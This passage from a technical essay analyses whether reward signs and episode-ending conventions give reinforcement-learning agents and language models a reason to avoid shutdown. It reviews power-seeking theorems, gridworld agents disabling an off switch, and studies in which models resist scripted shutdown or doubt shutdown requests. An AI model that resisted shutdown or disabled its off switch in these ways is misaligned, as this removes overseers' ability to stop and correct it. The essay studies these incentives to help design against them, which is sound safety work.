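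Their version of the full Pac-Man game keeps the maze and the ghosts but drops the score. If the player moves left, a ghost kills it and the game stays forever on a game-over screen showing the final position of everything. If it moves any other way, it can still reach thousands of other states where the game can stay. Most reward functions give the highest reward to one of those states, so moving away from the ghost tends to be better, although few of these reward functions resemble the real game's score.

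However, a later death produces a different game-over screen, which is a different terminal state in the model. Many of the final states that the player can still reach by staying alive are therefore other ways of dying. The result gives most agents a reason to avoid dying right now, which is weaker than a reason to avoid dying at all. It also doesn't carry over directly to tasks where every episode ends in the same absorbing state. In the running example, the exit, the goal and the loop all lead to zero reward forever, so their long-run averages are equal and the theorem can't be used to rank them.

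How often the off state is best also depends on the agent's patience. In the small example with two rooms, an agent with γ = 0 considers only the next state. It has three to choose from, so the off state is best in a third of cases. With independent rewards between 0 and 1, that share falls to about 24% as γ approaches 1, because a patient agent also considers the states further inside the rooms.

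The 2021 version of the theorem guarantees only that reward functions favouring shutdown never outnumber those favouring survival. Turner and Tadepalli add a margin: if each reward function that favours shutdown has n rearrangements that favour survival, and no two share a rearrangement, then those favouring survival outnumber the rest by at least n to 1. They also show that the result doesn't require the agent to be optimal, or even to have a goal. An agent that ignores its rewards and picks one of the three Pac-Man endings at random avoids the ghost two-thirds of the time. This makes the result more general, but it also means that an agent can survive in most cases without survival being a means to anything.

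### How often shutdown is the best choice

A simpler calculation separates the effect of choice from the effect of reward sign. An agent chooses once between being off and n other states, then stays in the chosen state forever.

If the rewards of all n + 1 states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/(n + 1). Adding the same constant to every reward, including the off state's, doesn't change which state has the highest reward, so this probability stays the same.

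Now suppose the designer fixes the off state at 0, and the other rewards are uniform between −1 and 1. Shutdown is best only if all the others are negative. Each is negative half the time, so the probability is 2^−n. If the designer then adds a constant c between −1 and 1 to the other rewards and leaves the off state at 0, the probability becomes

((1 − c)/2)^n

The table gives the chance that shutdown is the best choice.

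| Rewards | 1 other state | 2 others | 10 others | 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off state follows the same distribution | 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| Off state at 0, others from −1 to 1 | 50% | 25% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| Off state at 0, others lowered by 0.5 | 75% | 56% | 6% | almost 0 |
| Off state at 0, others lowered by 0.9 | 95% | 90% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Off state at 0, others lowered by 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
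| Off state at 0, others raised by 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first four rows, shutdown becomes less likely to be the best option as the number of alternatives grows. This decline is the convergent part of the incentive, and it doesn't depend on positive rewards. In the fourth row, 95% of the rewards are negative, yet an agent with a hundred alternatives almost always finds one that is better than being off. The agent in the running example loses half a point per step and still avoids the exit for a similar reason, because one of its options is better than leaving even though most are worse.

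In the last two rows, the number of alternatives makes no difference because all the rewards lie on the same side of the off state's value. If every alternative gives less reward than being off, for example, the agent prefers shutdown whether it has one alternative or a hundred. These are the only rows where the sign of the reward alone determines the result. In the rows between, shifting the rewards changes how many alternatives it takes to make shutdown unlikely. If the designer shifts the off state's value by the same amount, the figures return to those in the second row.

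Some formal results about shutdown treat the off state differently from other states. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a proof in which switching off yields zero reward from then on, so the best policy resists shutdown whenever continuing has a value above zero. The proof is sound, but it cannot show how many reward functions meet that condition, because adding a large enough positive or negative constant to the rewards before shutdown could make all of the functions meet it or none.

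### Being off and doing nothing

The theorems of Turner and colleagues assume an agent that adds up rewards over time. Tarsney (2025) drops that assumption in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* The agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. It assigns a utility to each outcome and maximises expected utility. Tarsney draws the utilities at random, in a way that favours no outcome over another and rules none out.

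A destroyed agent can only do nothing, so it faces a single lottery over outcomes. A living agent could get the same lottery by choosing to do nothing, and it usually has other options too, so an agent with random utilities is more likely to choose survival. Sometimes the extra options let the agent shift the odds in any direction it wants. Survival is then strictly better for every agent that cares at all about the outcome, and such an agent would accept a small risk of something bad to survive.

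Tarsney admits that the step from living to doing nothing takes "a modicum of idealization". In terms of rewards, this means assuming that an idle agent earns as much as one that is off. The looping agent breaks this assumption because it earns half a point per step just for running. The agent at −3 breaks it in the other direction because it loses reward even when idle. Survival bias and termination bias are both departures from this assumption, and neither follows from an agent having something useful to do.

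An agent isn't always more likely to make the choice that leaves it more options, as another of Tarsney's examples shows. Going up gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Compared with going up, both lotteries move probability from A to B. An agent that prefers A to B therefore goes up and one that prefers B to A goes down, so the two choices are equally likely. Tarsney also points out that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others.

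### Even odds under random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more sceptical. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. Each way the world could turn out satisfies her desires to some degree, and these degrees are independent random numbers spread symmetrically around the same average.

If Sia has just two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. So if her only choice is whether to let someone press the button, random desires give no reason to expect her to resist. With more options, the chance that she picks a given one can fall below one half, but Gallow proves that it is always at least 1/2^(k − 1), where k is the number of options. This minimum is 25% with three options and 12.5% with four.

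In the calculation above there are n + 1 options, so the lower limit for shutdown is 2^−n. This is the figure in the table's second row, where the off state is at 0 and the other rewards are spread evenly around 0. An off state whose reward is always average is never exceptionally good, so it is the best option as rarely as Gallow's assumptions allow. If its reward varies like the others, it is sometimes the best by chance, and its probability of being best rises to 1/(n + 1). With ten alternatives, that probability is about one in a thousand if the off state's reward is fixed at 0 and one in eleven if it varies.

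Gallow finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many different outcomes, the good and bad ones tend to cancel out, so the act is seldom the best available. This could even favour shutdown, since Gallow suggests that keeping Sia alive may leave more to chance than ending her life if she is a new and disruptive presence in the world. In the extreme case, each alternative to shutdown is a gamble over so many outcomes that its expected value is close to the average, while shutdown leads to one known outcome. Shutdown is then the best choice almost half the time, however many alternatives there are. The figure of 1/(n + 1), by contrast, assumes that an agent that keeps running can choose where it ends up.

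Gallow does find a bias towards having more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, the first is the best only a tenth of the time, so she usually waits. This is close to Turner and colleagues' result. But Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that this bias is not the same as a bias towards survival. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which may kill her but lets her face the same choice again if she lives.

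If the game lasts at most ten rounds, she has eleven possible plans, because she can stop at any of the ten rounds or play them all. Ten of the eleven begin with pulling the trigger. If she were equally likely to adopt any plan, she would probably risk her life in the first round, although playing all ten rounds would kill her about 84% of the time.

Gallow concludes that we should not think Sia, an agent with random desires, is more likely than not to protect her own survival. That seems right when her situation is unspecified. It is less damaging to Turner and colleagues' argument than it sounds, because they assume that death closes off many outcomes the agent could otherwise choose between. In that situation, the bias Gallow finds towards options that leave more choices for later also favours survival. Gallow and Turner and colleagues disagree mostly about how often real decisions about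 shutdown have that structure, which neither proof can settle.

### Counting states in Dreamland

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that counting states is the wrong way to predict what an agent will do. Thorstad replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the shutdown theorem gives the opposite result, and most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

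In the calculation with independent rewards, Dreamland would have a 90% chance of containing the best state if it had 90 states and there were 10 outside it. If Turner and colleagues accept this, designers have an easy way to make agents retire. They could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all these dreams as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with that reply, but it would mean that we can also infer little from the number of states about how the agent will treat shutdown.

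The objection also undermines the counting in the Pac-Man example. Thousands of game-over screens count as thousands of options only for an agent whose rewards distinguish between them. An agent that cares only whether it ate the cherry has two kinds of ending to choose from. So the calculation has to count the outcomes that matter to the agent, which depend on its goal, but the theorems were supposed to hold for most goals without anyone having to know what the goal is.

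Thorstad's other objection is that counting the rearrangements of rewards that favour a behaviour doesn't show how likely that behaviour is. Someone who could either help an old lady across the street or rob her might value these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that the first person came close to having those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime without making a crime any more likely. Similarly, if designers have trained an agent to accept shutdown, it isn't lucky that the agent does so just because most rearrangements of its rewards would make it resist.

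Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that designers try to specify good reward functions and that some members of an orbit are more likely in practice than others, although they think it may be hard to find reward functions without bad incentives. The objection also applies to the sign of the reward, since designers don't choose it at random. They add a survival bonus to keep a robot on its feet, or a time penalty to make it hurry. We can't determine how common survival bias is among real agents by counting reward functions, because the answer depends on what designers usually do.

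Thorstad also repeats the point that an agent may not pursue something that would help with one goal, because its other goals may matter more to it. Gallow makes a similar point about becoming a billionaire, which would be useful but takes more time and effort than it is worth to most people. An agent that would benefit from surviving may likewise leave its off switch alone if the drawbacks of interfering are large enough.

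### Goals that take time

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, defends the conclusion by pointing out that some goals require the agent to keep operating for a certain length of time. If someone shuts the agent down before then, it achieves less of its goal. This follows from what it means for a goal to require continued operation. The argument involves no counting and no assumption about random desires, so Gallow's criticism of such assumptions doesn't apply.

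Clark describes the loss with a simple formula:

expected achievement = X − vL

X is what the agent would achieve if nobody intervened, v is the probability that somebody does, and L is the average loss when that happens. Suppose a task is worth 100 when complete and nothing before that. A 10% chance of early shutdown lowers its expected value to 90, and reducing that chance to 5% raises it to 95. The same calculation applies to different tasks, such as proving theorems or planting trees.

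Clark lists several exceptions. Some goals take time but don't require the agent, because it can delegate the work or start a process that runs by itself. An intervention may also correct the agent's mistakes, so L can be negative and the agent has a reason to welcome the intervention. Clark concedes that, with all its conditions attached, the claim is nearly true by definition. Clark also grants Gallow that the argument establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it can't be used to predict what an agent will do.

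The formula measures how much of the goal the agent achieves, so its lowest value is 0, and an agent can never do better by stopping before it has achieved anything. A reinforcement learning agent's return, however, can be negative. In the running example, the goal takes five steps to reach whatever the step reward is. At −0.5 per step, reaching it gives a return of 7.5, so an early shutdown would lower the agent's return. At −3 per step, reaching it gives a return of −5, so an early shutdown would leave the agent better off. Measured by its return, the agent in this second case has no goal that takes time to achieve, even though the task contains one.

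On Clark's argument, therefore, the sign of the reward has only a limited role. Negative step rewards remove the reason to survive only if they add up to more than the agent could gain by continuing. Most jobs that people want done take time and produce more value than they use up, so survival is probably useful to most agents that anyone would bother to build.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case where the designer wants the agent to shut down, but the agent comes to earn some reward just for taking steps towards shutting down. It may then stay on to keep collecting this reward.

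This agent can earn more by stepping towards the off switch and back for ever than by reaching it, like the imitators that alternated wrong moves with right ones. It avoids shutdown as persistently as a chess robot would, even though shutting down would serve its goal. It does so only because its reward is positive and an ending is worth zero.

### Giving the toy model something to lose

An agent that avoids an ending in a simple task could therefore be doing so for either reason. One way to tell which is to remove whatever the agent is supposed to be surviving for. Without the bonus of 10 at the goal in the running example, the agent at −0.5 leaves at once because it can only lose by continuing, so it had been staying for the goal. The agent at +0.5 goes round the loop as before, so it had not.

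A toy model must also include more than one goal to illustrate a claim about most goals. Suppose there are several goals, each five steps away and each ending the episode. Their bonuses are independent random numbers between −10 and 10. The exit still gives a reward of 0, and the loop still lasts 50 steps. The table shows how often leaving at once is best.

| Step reward | 1 goal | 5 goals | 10 goals |
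|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.5 | 62.5% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| −3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a step reward of −0.5, a goal is worth walking to only if its bonus is above 2.5. A single goal's bonus is usually too small, but the more goals there are, the less likely it is that all their bonuses are too small. The agent in this row avoids the exit because of the goals it can still reach, which is the pattern Bostrom and Omohundro describe. In the other two rows, the size and number of the bonuses don't matter, so those agents illustrate only the effect of the step reward.

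The value of the exit also matters. If leaving paid 5 instead of 0, the agent at −0.5 with ten goals would leave about 26% of the time instead of 0.9%, but with fifty goals that rate would fall to about 0.1%. The agent at +0.5 would ignore an exit worth 5 but would always take one worth 30, however many goals it had.

An experimenter would also have to rule out chance, since an agent that picked at random among the exit, the loop and ten goals would leave only one time in twelve. The experimenter could deduct reward from the agent for keeping the exit shut. An agent that values survival correctly should give up more reward when a better goal is within reach, and none when every goal's reward is smaller than the reward lost by walking to it.

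## Whether trained agents carry the incentive over to real shutdown

The calculations so far concern the best policy for a given reward. A real agent is a neural network trained on a limited range of situations, and in a new one it may behave quite differently from the best policy. Researchers still sometimes go from games to real shutdown in a single sentence. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) cites Burda and colleagues' curiosity-driven Atari agents as experimental support for the idea that advanced AI may resist shutdown. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) write that an agent that avoids ending a game is harmless, but that the same incentives may lead an agent in the real world to resist people who try to shut it down. Whether the incentives have that effect depends on what the network has learned.

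### Avoiding lava and avoiding a switch

An agent that stays alive in a game may have learned only how to respond to particular hazards, for example by jumping when a skull comes near. Or it may have learned to represent the end of the episode and work out which actions lead to it. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart in the game, but an agent that has only learned to jump over skulls has no reason to do anything about an off switch.

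*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) shows how narrow such learning can be. Its agents learned to reach a goal by crossing a bridge over a lake of lava, losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 at the goal. In the test, the bridge was one cell higher or lower than in training. Agents trained with two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points. Some ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. They had learned a route across the lake but no general aversion to lava. These were small networks trained on only one layout, so agents with more varied training would probably do better.

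Another task in the same collection has an off switch. The agent's direct route to the goal passes through a cell that interrupts it half the time. An interrupted agent stays in the cell, still losing a point per step, until the episode ends at 100 steps. Pressing a button elsewhere disables the interruption but requires a longer route. If the direct route takes ten steps and the detour adds five, the direct route returns 40 or −100 with equal probability, for an average of −30, while the detour returns 35. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not.

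A2C disabled the switch because doing so helped it reach the goal, like the agent at −0.5 in the running example. Survival bias cannot explain this, because every step had a negative reward. The points the agent kept losing while interrupted also made little difference. If the interruption had ended the episode after five steps, the direct route would have averaged 17.5 and the detour would still have returned 35. But the button was there in every training episode, so A2C could learn by trial and error that stepping on that cell increased its return, without learning what the button did.

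### The same reward, different algorithms

Rainbow ignored the button because it is based on Q-learning, which values a state by the best action available there and assumes that the agent will be able to carry it out. The calculation therefore leaves out overrides, in which a supervisor or a fault replaces the agent's chosen action. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove that the resulting policy is the best one for a world without overrides.

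Evolution strategies, by contrast, try out variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward, so an interruption that lowers the total counts against a variant. They can therefore favour policies that hide from a supervisor or disable an off switch in advance. A third algorithm, Sarsa, estimates the value of a state using the agent's next action. Overrides don't affect what it learns as long as the programmer uses the action the agent chose rather than the one it was forced to take.

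This matters for the analogy because two agents with the same task and reward can treat an off switch in opposite ways. But indifference has a drawback, because an agent that ignores overrides also fails to notice when it is damaging its own motors. It is also limited because, as Gunter and colleagues point out, this work concerns forced actions and has no shutdown state. Q-learning treats a done signal as part of the environment it learns about, so it does take account of the reward that stops there.

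### Learning about death without dying

A game agent can learn from thousands of deaths. If rewards are positive, the algorithm lowers its value estimates for the states that led to each death, and the next episode begins with the improved policy. The humanoid robot that Groth and colleagues trained fell over for about 2,000 episodes before it could balance. An agent facing permanent shutdown for the first time has no earlier shutdowns of its own to learn from.

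AIXI, the idealised learner that Martin and colleagues study, grows surer that it is safe with each risk it survives. The proof compares a risky world, which has some missing probability, with a safe twin that scales the remaining probabilities up to 1. Whichever percept arrives at a risky step, the safe twin had given it the higher probability, so the agent shifts its belief towards the safe twin. The odds of the risky world against the safe one change by a simple rule:

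new odds = old odds × (1 − chance of death at that step)

By Theorem 10, these odds never rise while the agent lives. At a 10% risk per step, even odds drop to about 0.005 after 50 steps. The chance of surviving 50 steps in the risky world is also about 0.005, so only about one agent in 200 would live to hold this mistaken belief. Surviving a bigger risk reassures the agent more, since surviving a 50% risk halves the odds in one step. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, because the agent only experiences histories in which it survives.

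Theorem 11 goes further and states that AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die at the next step shrinks to zero as it goes on living, however dangerous the world is. The theorem assumes that a computer program could calculate the true world's probabilities. The proof works by showing that AIXI's predictions approach those of the safe twin. The expected squared differences between the two, summed over the whole future, cannot exceed a finite number that depends on the length of the shortest program for the safe twin, so they must shrink towards zero.

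AIXI learns to discount a risk of death only by taking that risk and surviving, so it can still believe that other actions might kill it. In another example, one action is perfectly safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI always takes the safe action. As long as it does, an environment where the jump is fatal produces the same percepts as an otherwise identical one where the jump is harmless. The relative odds of the two therefore never change, and AIXI continues to believe that the jump might be fatal.

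AIXI's attitude to an off switch would depend on what triggers it. If people could have pressed the switch at any moment and never have, AIXI would come to expect that they never will, and would see less and less reason to guard against them. But if shutdown follows only from some action that AIXI has never taken, it could stay wary of that action indefinitely. In both cases AIXI reasons from its own record of survival, whereas a game policy is trained over many deaths. Language models can also draw on the large amount people have written about switching computers off.

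### Goals that training leaves open

If no off switch appeared in training, the training rewards alone do not determine how the agent will treat one. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to predict how it will behave. They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, which may differ from the reward its designers used. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal.

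One example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin always sits at the end of the level during training. The agent's behavior in training therefore fits two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the trained agent ignores it and runs to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it has never seen. The agent cannot return to any state from training, so the training-compatible goals can have any rewards in this new region. Krakovna and Kramar treat these goals as equally likely.

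Suppose one such goal gives a single reward of 20 for shutting down and 1 per step for staying in a certain room. At γ = 0.9, staying in the room is worth 10 in total, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well, but now shutdown is worth 1 and the room 200, so the agent keeps running. If there are n places that the agent can keep revisiting, each goal that favours shutdown has n swapped versions that favour running, provided γ is close enough to 1. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% when n is 9.

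The argument builds on the power-seeking theorem of Turner and Tadepalli, but it depends on the sign of the reward, unlike an argument that counts permanent off states. Shutdown here gives its reward only once, while a room gives its reward at every step, so Krakovna and Kramar have to assume that no reward is negative. If a designer subtracts 30 from both rewards in the example, shutting down gives -10 and the room gives -29 per step, or -290 in total. If the two rewards are then swapped, shutting down gives -29 and the room gives -100 in total. The agent shuts down in both cases, so the swap no longer produces a goal that favours running. The result therefore gives little reason to expect shutdown avoidance from an agent whose learned goal assigns a negative reward to every step.

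Thorstad rejects the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. Someone who finds an unattended albino snake, for example, could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. Having many other options doesn't make walking away unlikely, because the person has learned from other cases that stealing is wrong and snakes are dangerous. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn such general features, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour requests to stop could honour an unfamiliar kind of stop request.

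This objection to the figure of n/(n + 1) seems right, because training constrains behaviour in new situations even when it doesn't determine it. But it doesn't show which earlier cases the agent will treat as similar. The CoinRun agent also generalised from experience, and it went for the end of the level rather than the coin. A game agent with positive step rewards has experienced endings only as the point where reward stops, so if it generalises at all, it might well avoid an off switch. A language model trained to follow instructions might treat a shutdown request as another instruction. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more could improve safety.

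Gunter and colleagues study the opposite case, in which an agent already accepts shutdown and its surroundings then change a little. They assume that every policy within some margin ε of the best return reaches shutdown in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best return reaches shutdown in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless the agent "plays dead" by going to a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which it can escape.

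The agent at −3 in the running example illustrates both parts. Exiting returns 0 and walking to the goal returns −5, so raising the bonus at the goal by a point or two would not stop it from leaving. But if a designer added a second, nearly identical exit that reopened later, the agent could end up coming back. The theorem also requires a near-optimal agent and a known reward function, so it doesn't cover an agent that has learned a different goal from the one in its training reward, as in CoinRun.

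### What language models do when told to stop

Language model agents can read a shutdown notice, so researchers can test their response to an off switch without first training them on it. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

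An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction explicitly put shutdown before the current task, but fell to 2% when it put shutdown before any other instruction.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) built a similar test to find out why models resist shutdown. They counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if its very next move was to ask for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. With no instruction about shutdown, it complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. With an advance warning that it must allow shutdown, it complied in 84%. When the prompt also said that this took precedence over everything else and explained how to comply, it complied in 100%. It still complied in every run when the prompt added that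 a newer model would replace Gemini and that Gemini would be wiped. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each.

Gemini's written reasoning also supported this. In every run where it failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. It also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle in 33% of the non-compliant runs without the warning and 89% of those with it.

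The most useful result here comes from a control experiment in which the researchers returned to the original instructions but asked for shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. An agent rewarded for each step it runs would have as much reason to resist after finishing its task as before, whereas an agent that needs to keep running only to finish the task would no longer have a reason. The control is equivalent to removing the bonus at the goal in the running example, and the models behaved more like the agent at −0.5 than like the looping agent.

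Google DeepMind presents the results as evidence against an innate survival drive. A commenter on the post objects that no such drive is needed, because instrumental convergence already predicts that models will resist shutdown to finish a task. A co-author replies that the models may be reasoning narrowly, about this task and this shutdown, and that the results don't show that training gave them a general tendency to preserve themselves. The commenter answers that a means only has to be useful for many different tasks to be convergent. The commenter is closer here to Bostrom, whose thesis is about means and doesn't require a final desire to survive. But the co-author is right that a tendency which disappears when the prompt changes is weak evidence about any goal that training has instilled.

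Maths problems with a shutdown script are unusual enough that models may recognise them as a test. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) instead inserted shutdown requests into recordings of ordinary programming work. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, 50 from each of three settings, for a total of 63,000 tests.

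The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. On SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents, the rate was 1.4%. Rates varied a lot between models. Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in every setting.

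These rates are low partly because of the signature check. In earlier runs on Terminal-Bench 2 without it, Fable 5 failed to comply in 23% of tests and Qwen in 47.5%. Not every refusal to stop is a fault or a sign of self-preservation, because some caution is useful. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files the models read while working, Fable 5 stopped for only one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26.

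A separate model sorted the non-compliant responses by the reason they gave.

| Reason given | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task matters more than stopping | 25.8% | 22.0% | 12.0% |
| The work is almost done | 8.0% | 5.4% | 14.4% |
| The request may not be genuine | 20.7% | 38.6% | 7.8% |
| Agrees to stop but chooses to postpone | 18.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
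| Treats the request as a deadline | 0.7% | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| None | 9.1% | 23.9% | 52.1% |
| Any other reason | 17.1% | 9.3% | 7.8% |

The first two reasons fit survival as a means to an end. In one case, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine but still asked to postpone, because it had completed a fix and not yet submitted it. In all three settings, the models resisted least when told that the task had been cancelled. This would also make sense if they were continuing in order to finish the task, since a cancelled task is no longer worth finishing. In the runs without a signature check, however, they resisted least when a human overseer ordered an emergency halt.

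The evidence from the timing of resistance is less clear. In the running example, the agent at −0.5 loses more from a shutdown as it nears the goal, because fewer steps with negative reward remain. The value of continuing rises from 7.5 at the start to 9.5 one step from the end. For the looping agent at +0.5, it falls from 25 to 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified, resistance rose from 0.3% early in the recordings to 1.2% late, and models more often claimed to be nearly finished, as one would expect from agents trying to complete a task. But on Terminal-Bench 2, resistance peaked around the middle and then fell, along with the responses that put the task first. On SWE-chat, resistance hardly changed.

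A model's stated reason for a decision is also text that the model has produced, and it may not describe what led to the decision. Biyani and colleagues state that their labels do not establish motivation, and the largest group on SWE-bench Verified gave no reason at all. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) is similarly cautious about a simpler test, in which a small model chooses between the words KEEP and STOP. It counts choosing to keep running as shutdown avoidance, but not as proof of a self-preservation objective or intention.

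The tests in *ShutdownMod* also cover only goals given in the prompt, and only how a model responds after a shutdown request has arrived. A model that manipulated its operator into never sending one would score as fully compliant. More importantly for the comparison with game agents, neither this study nor Google DeepMind's changed the rewards used to train the models. The results make it more plausible that unfinished work can lead a model to resist shutdown, but they can't show whether a survival bias learned from step rewards would have the same effect.

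### An experiment that could decide it

Researchers could test whether the incentive carries over by training agents that differ only in a constant added to every step reward, then giving them an off switch they have never seen. The agents would need to behave alike in training, because otherwise a difference in how they respond to the switch might only reflect different habits, such as going in circles.

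The running example can produce such agents if training has no exit. With step rewards of +0.1, −0.5 and −3, walking to the goal returns 10.5, 7.5 and −5, while looping returns 5, −25 and −150. Walking to the goal is best in all three cases, so well-trained agents would all take the same route. The test would add a switch that ends the episode with a return of 0. The table shows what to expect, depending on what the agents have learned.

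| What training has taught the agent | +0.1 | −0.5 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the route | ignores the switch | ignores it | ignores it |
| To reach the goal, whatever the steps cost | avoids shutdown | avoids it | avoids it |
| To maximise return, with shutdown worth zero | avoids shutdown | avoids it | seeks it |

If the agent at −3 sought shutdown while the others avoided it, the bias from scoring endings at zero would have carried over to a new kind of ending. If all three avoided it, the goal would be the more likely reason. Blocking the way to the goal would then help to distinguish the agents at +0.1 and −0.5. An agent that maximises return at +0.1 should still avoid shutdown, because the loop is worth 5, but one at −0.5 should now seek it.

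An agent can avoid shutdown on purpose only if it can recognise it. Training could therefore include random episode endings that the agent can neither cause nor prevent, each preceded by a warning light. The agent would then learn what the light means without learning to control it. In the test, a switch would turn on the same light. The researchers would also need a harmless object as unfamiliar as the switch, to check whether the agents simply avoid new things.

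A second group of agents could train with the correction that De Asis and colleagues propose, which shifts the value of ending an episode along with the step rewards. For these agents, the constant no longer changes which policy is best. If their behaviour at the switch still varied with the constant, the cause would have to be something in how the networks learn.

A brief search turned up no published experiment of this kind. The off-switch task of Leike and colleagues comes closest, but the button was present during training and the step reward was always −1. Freire and colleagues compared rewards of +1 and −1, but in tasks without an off switch. Cullen and colleagues tested their DReST-trained agents on new grids, but DReST changes the whole form of the reward, not just a constant.

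For language models, a method developed by Biyani and colleagues already provides half of the experiment. They suggest using it on models deliberately trained to have misaligned goals. Researchers could also use it to compare copies of one model, fine-tuned on the same tasks with step rewards that differ only by a constant.

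## Choosing reward signs and defining endings in practice

Designers can remove much of the survival bias without waiting for that experiment. The bias comes from a few choices about rewards and endings that are easy to make by accident, but designers can fairly easily make them deliberately instead. Engineers developed most of the methods below to help agents learn their tasks, so each one leaves part of the shutdown problem unsolved.

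### Learning what an ending is worth

The most direct remedy is to replace the default value of zero for an episode's ending. The designer can choose this number by hand in a simple task, but nobody knows the right number in adversarial imitation learning, because the step rewards come from a discriminator that changes throughout training. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore use the discriminator to set the ending's value too.

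Their method adds one step in the absorbing state to every finished episode, both the expert's and the agent's. The agent's observation gets an extra entry, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 everywhere else. In the absorbing state all the other entries are 0. The discriminator judges this step like any other, which produces a reward r(end), and the return from the last real step becomes

return = r(last step) + γ r(end) + γ² r(end) + …

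The method's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. With an ideal discriminator, trained on equal numbers of steps from the expert and the agent, it equals the logarithm of how many times more common a step is in the expert's data than in the agent's. Suppose the expert finishes a task in 5 steps, so that one in six of its recorded steps is absorbing. If the agent takes 50 steps, one in 51 of its steps is absorbing. The reward for the absorbing state is then log(51/6), or about +2.1, and the agent learns to finish. If the expert is a walking robot that lasts 50 steps and the agent falls after 5, the reward is about −2.1, and the agent learns to stay up. The designer therefore doesn't have to know in advance whether the agent should finish quickly or keep going.

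On the two robot-arm tasks where the never-negative formula had failed, the full method quickly learned to imitate the same human demonstrations. That comparison changed both the reward formula and the treatment of endings, so it can't separate their effects. But Kostrikov and colleagues also found that a formula that gives both positive and negative rewards still needs a learned reward for the absorbing state. The method needed about a tenth as much practice in the environment as usual, but this gain came from reusing old experience, not from the treatment of endings.

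They also tried summing the endless series directly as γ r(end)/(1 − γ), but this was much less stable. This is probably because the formula multiplies r(end) by 99 when γ is 0.99, so a change of 0.1 in the discriminator's output moves the value of the ending by almost 10. A designer who sets the reward by hand can overlook the same multiplication. A reward of −0.1 per step in the absorbing state seems small, but it makes an ending worth −9.9.

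The learned value depends on the endings in the demonstrations. If nobody switched the expert off, the data contain no example of how to treat an off switch. All endings also lead to the same absorbing state, because its observation contains only the marker. A robot that reaches its goal and one that drives into a wall therefore get the same reward afterwards, and the reward can distinguish the two endings only at the last real step.

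### Matching the sign to the meaning of the ending

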